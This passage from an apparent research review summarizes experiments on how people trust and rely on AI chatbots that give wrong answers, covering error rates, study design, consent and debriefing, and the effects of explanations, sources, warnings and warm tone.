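| explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 78.4% |

Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, so it mainly made people more accepting. Adding sources instead raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so people distinguished the two better, though their overall willingness to agree hardly changed.

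The negative differences mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because of the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answer often matched what participants already believed. Sensitivity in such a study depends on people's prior knowledge as well as on the chatbot.

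Overall accuracy cannot replace these measures, because it depends on the error rate. Someone who accepts every output is right 90% of the time if 10% of outputs are wrong, but only half the time if 50% are wrong, even though they behave the same way in both cases.

Estimating F also requires enough wrong outputs. A participant who sees only one error either accepts or rejects it, so their personal F can only be 100% or 0%.

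### How many people see an error

If each output has the same independent chance r of being wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n outputs is

(1 − r)ⁿ

At an error rate of 10%, a participant who sees ten outputs has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no errors. At 4%, which is close to the share of claims that gpt-5-thinking got wrong with web access, the chance is 66% (0.96¹⁰), so about two thirds of participants would have no errors to respond to.

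For a 95% chance of at least one error in n outputs with error rate r, (1 − r)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. So n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), which gives 29 outputs at a 10% error rate and 74 at 4%. Few people would read 74 answers attentively for a few dollars.

The last column of the next table shows how many participants a study needs to estimate F to within five percentage points. If F is about 50%, this takes 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 385 wrong outputs. Each participant sees ten outputs.

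| Error rate | Participants who see no errors in ten outputs | Outputs for a 95% chance of at least one error | Participants needed for 385 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66% | 74 | 963 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 | 385 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 | 129 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 77 |

These numbers are minimums because they are enough only if every response is independent. A trusting participant is likely to accept all five of the errors they see, so 77 people would not be enough at 50%. Comparing two versions of a chatbot with the same precision for each would double the numbers.

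A low error rate also shrinks the average effect of errors on a group, because many participants never see one. Suppose seeing one error lowers a person's later reliance by ten percentage points, and further errors change nothing. At a 4% error rate, only 34% of participants see an error in ten outputs, so the group's average reliance falls by just 3.4 points. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting this smaller drop would take about nine times as many people as an experiment in which everyone in the group sees an error. At a 10% error rate, it would take about 2.4 times as many.

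Exact counts solve this part of the problem, because everyone in a 10% group sees one error. They also keep the groups distinct. With random draws, 7% of a 10% group would see three or more errors in ten, while 15% of a 30% group would see one or none. But exact counts do not supply more wrong outputs in total. A 10% group still yields only one per person, which is why many experimenters set the rate at 50%. (Whether people respond to rare errors in the same way is a separate question.)

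With a live model, fewer participants would see an error than with random draws at the same average rate, because a live model's errors cluster. If half of the participants ask easy questions with no chance of an error and the other half face an error rate of 8%, the average is 4%. But 72% of participants would see no errors in ten outputs, compared with 66% if everyone faced a 4% rate.

### Consent, debriefing and correction

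Participants in these experiments see false statements and may go on believing some of them. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people answered questions as witnesses, and 29.2% of those whose survey contained misleading questions still had false memories a week later. Experimenters therefore have a duty to correct the falsehoods as well as to get consent.

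Full disclosure in advance would change the behaviour under study. Nahar and colleagues told all participants beforehand that a machine had written the texts and that some might contain hallucinations. This was honest, but it in effect warned even the group that saw no warning label, so the results may understate how readily people believe false answers in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues disclosed less. In the consent form, they told participants that the study required some deception, without saying what it was, and promised a full explanation afterwards. They also told participants in the instructions that the advisor might not always be correct.

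Debriefing, the explanation participants receive after a study, can be more or less specific. Kim and colleagues reminded participants that some responses might have been inaccurate. Jones and colleagues told participants that the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for particular answers, and gave them the correct answer to every question. Giving the correct answers is the better correction, because people who receive only a general reminder have to guess which statements were false and may doubt true ones.

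When participants use a live model, a debriefing that lists every correct answer may still leave some falsehoods uncorrected. A model that defends a wrong answer about physics may invent a law to support it, and the correct answer alone does not show that the law is false. Correcting every falsehood would require someone to check each transcript. Prepared answers avoid this problem because the experimenter knows every false statement in advance and can correct them all. Participants who quit partway through may miss the debriefing unless the researchers can contact them.

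Children need more protection. Ozturk and colleagues obtained written consent from parents and agreement from the children, who were 8 to 18 years old. The tool made replies false without any sign that it was doing so. Children could not turn this setting off, but they could send a reply to another model for fact-checking. The researchers justified the false replies by arguing that children need to see mistakes to learn about hallucination. But the setting applied to a whole course, and every child in the workshops did the same activities, whether or not they were part of the research, so children whose parents had not consented to the research probably saw false replies too.

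## Experiments that vary the error rate

People who notice how often an AI tool is wrong should rely on it less as its error rate rises. To test this, an experimenter has to show groups different error rates and then ask everyone to make the same decision. Anthis and colleagues ran such a test with 577 US adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written prompts.

In the first phase, participants watched the tool try to reproduce ten sketched diagrams. For each one, they saw the sketch and a prompt that a hypothetical person had written, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and earned $0.10 if they guessed right. The diagrams ranged from a chain of three items to seven items with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. A summary then gave the percentage of failures.

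In the second phase, participants saw eight sketches. For each one, they rated how hard it looked and bid for the chance to use the tool. Anyone who won the chance wrote a prompt and earned $0.50 if the tool drew the right diagram. Participants did not learn whether their own prompts had worked until the end, so they could base their bids only on the first phase and what they already thought about AI.

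### Why it pays to bid honestly

Anthis and colleagues used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which economists use to measure how much a person values something. The participant bids the most they would pay, and a computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant pays the price, not the bid, and gets the chance to use the tool. Otherwise, they pay nothing and do not use it.

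If someone thinks the tool has a 70% chance of success, using it is worth 0.7 × $0.50, or $0.35, to them on average. If they bid $0.45 and the price is $0.40, they overpay by $0.05. If they bid $0.25 and the price is $0.30, they miss an average gain of $0.05. Bidding exactly $0.35 avoids both mistakes. The bid determines only whether they buy, so bidding lower does not get them a discount.

The penalty for a poor bid is small, however. Suppose that every price from zero to $0.50 is equally likely, and that the chance is worth v dollars. Someone who bids b buys with probability b/0.50 and pays b/2 on average, so their average profit is

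(b/0.50) × (v − b/2) = 2vb − b²

The average profit is highest when b equals v. A bid that is off by x dollars lowers it by x² dollars, so a bid ten cents too high or too low costs only one cent.

Some people also misunderstand the procedure. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott used it to measure the value of a card that participants could exchange for $2, but the bids differed from $2. They argue that some participants thought they would have to pay their own bid. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the result, but found that the same misunderstanding could not explain what people did in closely related versions. Anthis and colleagues gave participants a short tutorial, and nobody reported being confused, although people who misunderstand a procedure may not know it.

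### A weak response to errors

Bids fell as the number of errors rose. The table compares the bids with a risk-neutral benchmark, the bid of someone who cared only about their average winnings and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstrations. The last column gives the success rate at which the mean bid would match the benchmark.

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Risk-neutral benchmark | Mean bid | Success rate that would justify the bid |
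|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

The drops from one error to three (p = 0.009) and from three to five (p = 0.028) were both statistically significant. Both tests were one-sided, which is reasonable because Anthis and colleagues had registered the prediction in advance. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.055 for the second drop, so the evidence for it is weaker.

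As the number of errors rose from one to five, bids fell by $0.06 while the benchmark fell by $0.20. Bids were furthest below the benchmark among people who saw the most reliable tool, at $0.18, compared with $0.04 among those who saw the least reliable one. By this measure, underuse of a good tool was a bigger problem than overuse of a bad one.

This does not prove that participants were irrational. Someone else had written the prompts in the demonstrations, and now participants had to write their own. A person who expected to write a usable prompt only 60% of the time would be right to bid $0.27 after one error, but should bid $0.15 after five, when the actual mean was $0.21. Participants may also have believed that they would pay their own bid. If all prices are equally likely, that belief would lead them to bid half of the benchmark, or about $0.13 after five errors. Both explanations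 can account for low bids but not for such a small drop between one error and five.

Other explanations could account for the small drop. The tasks in the second phase differed from the demonstrations, so the success rate might not have carried over. Ten attempts are also limited evidence. If a participant's earlier experience with AI counted as much as 23 more attempts, four extra failures would be four out of 33, or about 12%, which would lower a $0.50 bid by $0.06. Participants who bid roughly at random would also have pulled all three averages towards the middle of the scale, about $0.25. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

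### Errors on easy and hard tasks

AI tools sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more, because they are more surprising and make the tool less predictable. Participants bid $0.23 on average after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). The gap was also no larger among people who saw several errors than among those who saw one (p = 0.733). But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of about three cents, as large as the effect of seeing three errors instead of one.

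A fourth hypothesis predicted that easy errors would lower bids at least as much as hard errors that outnumbered them by two, within a margin of $0.05. Three easy errors passed this test against five hard ones (p = 0.016), but one easy error narrowly failed it against three hard ones (p = 0.050). Neither result reveals much about difficulty, because two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents. With a five-cent margin, the hypothesis could pass even if easy and hard errors had the same effect.

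Anthis and colleagues did find a difference in one group in an exploratory analysis. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. They also bid $0.09 less than people who followed AI more closely and saw the same five easy errors. People who know little about what AI can do may take a failure on a simple task as a sign that the tool is useless.

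This result needs replication. The researchers did not predict it, and they made 63 comparisons in this part of the analysis, though they corrected for that number. The standard errors are also about as small as in the main comparisons, although those involved at least four times as many people. The exploratory tests may therefore have treated each person's eight bids as independent, which would overstate the evidence.

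### Algorithm aversion

The small drop in bids seems to conflict with an older finding that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict how well MBA students had done, using their application data. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true results, a second made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

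Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on this task, and 90–97% more on a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though most of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. The same happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. Seeing the larger human errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose human forecasts.

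The drop was not always large. In the biggest experiment, with 1,036 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. In this group, 63% of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 55% of those who had.

Some loss of confidence was also justified, though people were still wrong to switch to a worse forecaster. In the same experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it got only six. People who had seen its forecasts still expected about 15.

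Algorithm aversion therefore does not show how people respond to different error rates. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen a model's record with people who had not, so expectations matter as much as errors. In the diagram experiment, everyone saw at least one failure, so the design would miss the effect of the first error, even if that error had the largest effect. The low bids after a single error are at least consistent with this possibility.

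The same researchers later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Chatbot users can usually edit or ignore part of an answer, so their aversion may be milder than that of people who must accept a model's forecasts unchanged.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Earlier research on automation showed that people do not always stop relying on a machine that fails. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Yu and colleagues studied a simulated factory line and found that users' trust settled at a level that tracked the system's accuracy, although failures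 affected trust more than successes did.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) separated the accuracy participants were told a model had from the accuracy they observed. Participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 predictions, they gave an answer, saw the model's, and could then change their own. After the first 20, a screen showed them their own accuracy so far and the model's.

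In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, while others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions, which were 80% accurate in the first half. Before getting feedback, people followed the model more often if they had read that its accuracy was high. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after initially disagreeing with it. After the feedback, it accounted for only about 1%.

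In the first half of the second experiment, the model was right either every time or only 55% of the time. People who had read that its accuracy was 90% still followed it more than those who had read 60% if it had been right every time, but the stated accuracy no longer made a detectable difference if it had performed poorly. It did in the third experiment, probably because the two stated accuracies were further apart, at 50% and 90%.

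The third experiment, with 1,042 people, is the closest to the diagram experiment. The model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time in the first half, depending on the participant, and all participants saw the same predictions in the second half. People switched to the model's answer more often if it had been more accurate in the first half, whichever accuracy figure they had read beforehand. A published accuracy figure may shape how people first use a tool, but their own experience can soon outweigh it.

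In all ten groups of the first experiment, people agreed with the model more after the feedback, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it was right only 80% of the time. This looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's accuracy with their own, since fewer than 4% of participants had matched it. The main exception came in the second experiment, when a model with a stated accuracy of 90% was right only 55% of the time. Even people who had done worse than that did not clearly follow it more after the feedback.

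Two differences in design may explain the conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants often rejected a model that had outperformed them. In the speed-dating experiments, people saw only a total and did not find out which predictions were wrong. They could also accept or reject each prediction, so someone who doubted the model could still follow it on cases where they had no view of their own. Dietvorst's participants had to choose either the model's predictions or their own for a whole set.

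### Confident errors

Hallucinations carry no sign of doubt, so experiments on confident errors are especially relevant. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) ran a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. Participants saw 60 answers, each with a percentage for the system's confidence. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision, and then learned whether the answer was right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

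In the control group, the system was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was usually higher when it was right. Another group saw ten answers like these, then five wrong answers with confidence of 70% or more, then 45 more like the first ten. The control group bet seven cents on average and judged answers correctly 89% of the time. The group that saw the confident errors bet five cents on average and judged answers correctly 78% of the time.

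The five errors raised the game's expected error rate only from 30% to about 36%. Their effect seems large for such a small increase, but they came one after another and also made the confidence figures less credible. Another group saw five right answers with low confidence, and its bets fell less. Users seem to forgive low confidence in right answers more readily than high confidence in wrong ones.

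Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors in a row | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ |

Bets fell as the number of errors rose to five, then levelled off. The drop after a single error was not statistically significant. After five errors, bets had not recovered by the last third of the game, even though the system had gone back to normal. When only the maths questions or only the trivia questions included confident errors, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that type and also fell by 0.5 cents on the other.

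These bets measure reliance less directly than the bids for the diagram tool do. Participants bet on their own judgement of each answer, so someone certain that the system was wrong could bet the full ten cents. A low bet means that the person was unsure whether to believe the answer, not that they rejected it.

### The timing and severity of one error

Two tools with the same error rate can make very different mistakes. Freel and colleagues showed 364 people 14 images that an AI system had classified. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Control groups saw no mistakes, while the other groups saw one false alarm, in which the system flagged something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm was severe or mild, and came first, last or at a random point.

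Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.03 in the severe groups and 3.27 in the mild ones. A severe mistake on the last image produced the lowest average, 2.72, while a mild one in the same position produced 3.35. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some who saw the mistake first said the correct answers that followed had changed their minds.

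The effect of a severe final mistake may differ between the two settings. In the military setting, trust was 0.85 points lower after such a mistake than after no mistake, a statistically significant difference. In the social media setting, it was 0.55 points lower, which was not significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that the stakes matter, but there is only weak evidence for this. The 16 groups had about 23 people each, too few to detect a moderate drop reliably, and the setting had no significant overall effect. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistake, severity and timing each still mattered, but the evidence that a late error is especially harmful when it is severe became weaker (p = 0.08).

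People gave their ratings just after the last image, so a final mistake was still fresh in their minds. Freel and colleagues did not test whether the extra loss of trust would last. Earlier experiments with robots gave conflicting results about timing. One found that late failures did more harm, while another found that severe early failures did.

### The size and shape of the effect

In most of these experiments, people relied less on a system after seeing it make more errors. The size of the drop varied, partly because the experiments measured different things. Raising the error rate from one in ten to five in ten lowered bids for the diagram tool by 12% of the $0.50 reward. Five confident errors lowered bets in the question-answering game by 20% of the maximum. In the military setting, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 21% of the rating scale, although it was the only mistake in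 14 images. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how people will react unless the errors are of a similar kind.

The shape of the effect is also uncertain. In the betting game, the drop levelled off after five errors. Bids for the diagram tool fell by three cents and then two, which might be the start of a similar curve, but the figures are rounded and cover only three error rates, so a straight line fits just as well. Anthis and colleagues had no group that saw a perfect tool, so their results cannot show whether the first error matters more than later ones.

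Participants' expectations probably explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants expected far too much of the model and lost confidence when they saw its record. Most of Yin and colleagues' participants learned that the model was more accurate than they were, and followed it more. A 20% error rate could disappoint someone who expected perfection but impress someone who had just made twice as many mistakes.

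### Trust ratings and behavior

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system because asking is easier than measuring their behavior. Reported trust and behavior usually move in the same direction. In all three of Yin and colleagues' experiments, self-reported trust followed much the same pattern as how often people switched to the model's answers.

People's confidence in a model can still differ from their willingness to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that lower confidence explained only part of the move away from the model. Among people who were equally confident in the model and the human, most chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's forecasts, rather than splitting evenly as their confidence ratings alone would suggest.

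The diagram experiment may be another example. Before and after the tasks, participants rated how useful they find AI, using statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Errors on easy diagrams made these ratings less favourable than errors on hard ones did (p = 0.036), but did not significantly lower bids. However, bids moved in the same direction as the ratings, and the ratings were about AI in general, so this does not establish that ratings and behavior diverged. A person could come to think less of AI and still find it worth 25 cents to try this particular tool.

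Some studies record behavior but do not test whether errors change it. In *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than AI-sourced snippets* (2024), 199 people answered three hard questions with advice from an AI assistant. Those who learned that its second answer was wrong rated their trust at 4.20 out of 7 on the next question, compared with 4.66 for those who got a right answer. The researchers also recorded whether people followed the advice, but they compared this only between ChatGPT and Google's search snippets, and found no significant difference. They did not report whether people were less likely to follow advice after a wrong answer.

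## Experiments that hold the error rate fixed

Most experimenters hold the error rate constant for everyone, often at half of all answers, and vary what accompanies an answer, such as an explanation, a warning or a friendly tone. Such a change may help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may only make them accept fewer answers of either kind, so that they avoid some errors but also reject more correct answers.

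Blanchard and colleagues divide the cues that might make a user suspicious into two types. Some are features of the response, such as a citation or a contradiction. Others come from knowing that a type of content, such as medical guidance, tends to contain errors. Most of the experiments they review test features of the response, and none compares types of content, so it is unclear whether users scrutinize a drug dosage more closely than a museum's opening hours. Nearly all the studies measure reliance, so they provide stronger evidence about what people accept than about what they doubt or check.

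### Explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. These participants looked for sources and took contradictions as a sign that an answer might be wrong. The researchers then ran the Theta experiment with 308 US adults. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. In each set of four, one answer came with an explanation, one with three links, one with both and one with neither.

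In this experiment, explanations mostly made people more likely to accept answers, while links helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect of links on agreement differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), but the effect of explanations did not.

When Theta explained its answer, participants rated how well it justified the answer at 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of wrong answers that participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about, from 65% with no explanation or links to 28%.

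Contradictions made explanations less persuasive. One of Theta's responses stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Participants still agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations (p = 0.002) and 73% of those with no explanation.

The experimenters did not assign these contradictions, so the three wrong answers that had them may have been less believable for other reasons. A cleaner test would use two explanations for the same wrong answer, one with a contradiction and one without.

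The links were also better than those a chatbot often provides. All led to real, relevant pages, which were mostly accurate. In the HalluHard benchmark, by contrast, models with web search often cited real sources that did not support their claims. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links might increase over-reliance by making a response look trustworthy.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

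Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. In their experiment, 400 US adults answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The LSAT advice was wrong half the time.

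One group saw the advice with nothing added. A second saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw words the model had given a low probability highlighted in color, red below about 37% and pink below about 61%. A fourth saw the advice without its final answer and had to work it out from the rest.

The table shows how often people switched to the LSAT advice when it differed from their first answer. The difference again stands for sensitivity, and the average for willingness to accept.

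| Version of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing added | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 61% |
| disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 57.5% |
| highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 45% |
| final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 47.5% |

Highlighting mainly made people accept less advice. It lowered their use of wrong advice by 18 points (p = 0.01) and their use of right advice by 14, although the second drop was not statistically significant. Leaving out the answer lowered the use of wrong advice by 19 points (p = 0.002) and of right advice by 8. Only the disclaimer seemed to improve people's judgment without making them much less willing to accept advice.

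The evidence for the disclaimer is weaker than it appears in the table. Bo and colleagues found that the ratio of the first column to the second was significantly higher with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). But they made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks and, as planned in advance, did not correct for multiple comparisons. At least one or two of the p-values would probably fall below 0.05 by chance.

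The ratio can also rise when people accept less advice. In the jar task, people who saw plain advice fully adopted it 47% of the time when it was better than their own estimate, and 32% of the time when it was not. With the disclaimer, the figures were 39% and 21%. The ratio rose from 1.45 to 1.91, but the difference between the percentages grew only from 15 to 18 points. Neither the disclaimer nor the other two changes significantly improved the ratio in the jar task.

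Leaving out the answer had a larger effect there because participants had to do the last calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Many people apparently decided the calculation was not worth the trouble. This protected them from bad advice only because they ignored both good and bad advice.

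The disclaimer may have worked better on the LSAT because a careful reader can check a logical argument by thinking about it. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to use outside sources, so participants had no other way to verify the advice. Rereading a response would not help someone check a birthday or the meaning of PGGB. The researchers deliberately avoided factual questions, where a model's missing knowledge causes the most trouble.

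Across the four groups, participants' confidence in their LSAT answers rose more when they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than when they had made the right choice (p = 0.02). People who use a chatbot to settle a doubt may therefore feel most confident when it has misled them. Over-reliance is probably also greater in ordinary use than in the experiment, since many people ask a chatbot before trying to answer themselves.

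### Warnings and doubt

In an early test of general warnings, Nahar and colleagues showed 419 participants 18 answers each, 12 of them false. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Type of answer | Rating without warning | Rating with warning | p |
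|---|---|---|---|
| true | 3.98 | 4.00 | 0.67 |
| minor falsehood | 3.29 | 3.13 | 0.03 |
| major falsehood | 2.56 | 2.30 | 0.002 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers without lowering those of true ones, so it improved people's ability to tell them apart. But the effects were small. Participants recognized 32% of minor falsehoods with the warning and 25% without it. The consent process had already alerted both groups, so the experiment measures the effect of repeating a warning rather than giving a first one.

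Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. The warning led them to dislike more of the false answers, but did not significantly change how many they liked or shared. A user who doubts an answer may still pass it on because it is funny or surprising.

Later studies found that warnings had little effect on decisions. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the notice that ChatGPT displays. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, the notice did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice when working on diagnoses. The review does not give the error rate, sample size or effect size, so it is unclear how large an effect the trial could have missed.

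Spearing and colleagues (2025) tested a general disclaimer and a stronger message that tried to discredit AI as a source before people read its misinformation. Blanchard and colleagues report that the stronger message lowered general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the falsehoods people read. They do not give the error rate, sample size or effect size. Someone can agree that chatbots are unreliable and still believe a particular answer, especially if nothing in it looks wrong.

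These results are easier to reconcile if skepticism and reliance are separate. Nahar and colleagues asked people to judge accuracy, which is close to measuring skepticism, and found a small improvement. Kıyak and colleagues looked at whether people used advice, which is reliance, and found no improvement. The studies also differ in participants and tasks, so this explanation needs a test in which the same people rate an answer and then act on it.

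A warning about specific weaknesses seems more promising than a general one. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave participants descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions improved error detection and appropriate reliance across three kinds of task. Such descriptions give people a reason to doubt some answers more than others, which a notice attached to every answer cannot do.

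### Warm and polite chatbots

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a friendly manner makes people more trusting. They randomly assigned 199 participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one, and each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. The warm chatbot gave the same answers, but with emojis and emotional language. It opened with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

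When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm (p = 0.030). The estimated effect would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%. When the chatbot was right, the estimated effect was almost the same (50% to about 66%), but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

Yazan and colleagues emphasize the effect on wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant. But the estimated effects on right and wrong answers are so similar that there is little reason to think warmth affects them differently. A better reading is that warmth may make people more accepting of answers in general. Even this is uncertain, since the effect across all answers was also not significant (p = 0.077), and warmth had no detectable effect on the accuracy of participants' own answers.

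The difference in tone was also modest. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.7 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.8. Only seven people mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers, and they disagreed about whether it made the chatbot more credible.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about politeness in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. Participants took a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot that mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones. The researchers measured both sensitivity and response bias, but the review by Blanchard and colleagues doesn't give the values of either measure, the sample size or the error rate. We therefore can't tell from the review whether politeness improved people's judgment or just made them more cautious.

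Politeness and warmth may also have different effects, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict. A polite chatbot can sound formal, while the warm one in Yazan and colleagues' experiment sounded like an enthusiastic friend.

### Who checks, and which answers

In the two experiments that recorded checking, participants did not check wrong answers more often than right ones, so checking protected them less than it could have. Kim and colleagues found that, without an explanation, participants opened a link for 28% of both right and wrong answers. With an explanation, they did so for 25% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they could.

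When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. So 63% of the responses from people who opened a link were still wrong, even though the source probably contained the right answer. The links may not account for all of the 13-point difference, because people who chose to open them may have been more careful anyway.

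The browser logs in Yazan and colleagues' experiment show a similar split between people. Eighty-two participants visited web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on these visits (p = 0.92). People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sites but more likely to send the same chatbot another message. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor check, since it may repeat the error.

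Visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages did not predict more accurate answers either. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. For example, they asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. Many sources give Estonia in 2000 as the answer, but the researchers counted France in 2009 as correct because Estonia had not framed access as a basic right. Someone who searched the web could easily find support for the chatbot's wrong answer. Searching might help much more on a question with one clear answer, such as the meaning of PGGB.

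Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as a way to check answers. But participants were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did. People who seek a second AI opinion may just be better at this kind of task. Testing whether the second opinion itself helps would require a trial that randomly assigned people to consult a second chatbot.

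Knowledge of AI may improve people's judgment when they check a chatbot's answers. Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did not check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.012) and not significantly less accurate when it was right. They seem to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more distrustful in general. However, the experiment did not assign people different levels of knowledge, so it cannot establish that knowledge caused the difference.

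### Signs of reliance during a task

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of over-reliance in how people worked. They gave 77 participants three kinds of task with GPT-4, each with a 15-minute limit. In the first, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, and GPT-4's responses supported an incorrect ranking. In the second, participants summarized a 700-word science article, and in the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted 11 falsehoods for the summary task and 20 for the trip.

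A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. Software grouped similar stretches of activity, lasting ten seconds to a minute, and compared them with the participants' over-reliance scores. For the summary and trip tasks, the over-reliance score was the share of planted falsehoods the participant kept, and for the ranking task it was how much worse the participant did with the model than without it.

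In the trip task, groups of activity with high over-reliance scores typically included five or six copy or paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs. Groups with low scores included one to three a minute, sometimes followed by editing. In the summary task, people with low scores often read through the task page before turning to the model. In the ranking task, some people with high scores switched between the model and their own list three or four times in ten seconds, while those with low scores tended to read the model's answer once and then rank the items themselves.

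Nine people with high scores in the ranking task paused, apparently unsure about the model's ranking, and then asked it to explain. One objected that there is no air on the moon. The nine tended to accept the ranking anyway, and one participant wrote of such a discussion that "it convinced me". They were skeptical, but they took their doubts to the same model that had made the error, and the researchers had instructed it to defend its falsehoods.

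Such signs could help a chatbot decide when to suggest checking a fact, but they do not yet measure poor judgment. Liu and colleagues had no group working with a model without planted errors. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs will keep more true statements as well as more falsehoods. The instructions also encouraged heavy use, because participants had to work with the model and might lose some of their pay if they did not take the experiment seriously. Low scores may therefore show that people used the model less, not that they were better at spotting its errors.

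### What might reverse at a lower error rate

Some of these results would probably reverse if the AI made fewer errors, because a rise in agreement with right answers would matter more than a rise in agreement with wrong ones. With r for the error rate, and H and F again for the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, their accuracy on a question with two options is

(1 − r) × H + r × (1 − F)

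Applying this formula to the results of Kim and colleagues shows what would happen if people treated each type of answer in the same way at other error rates:

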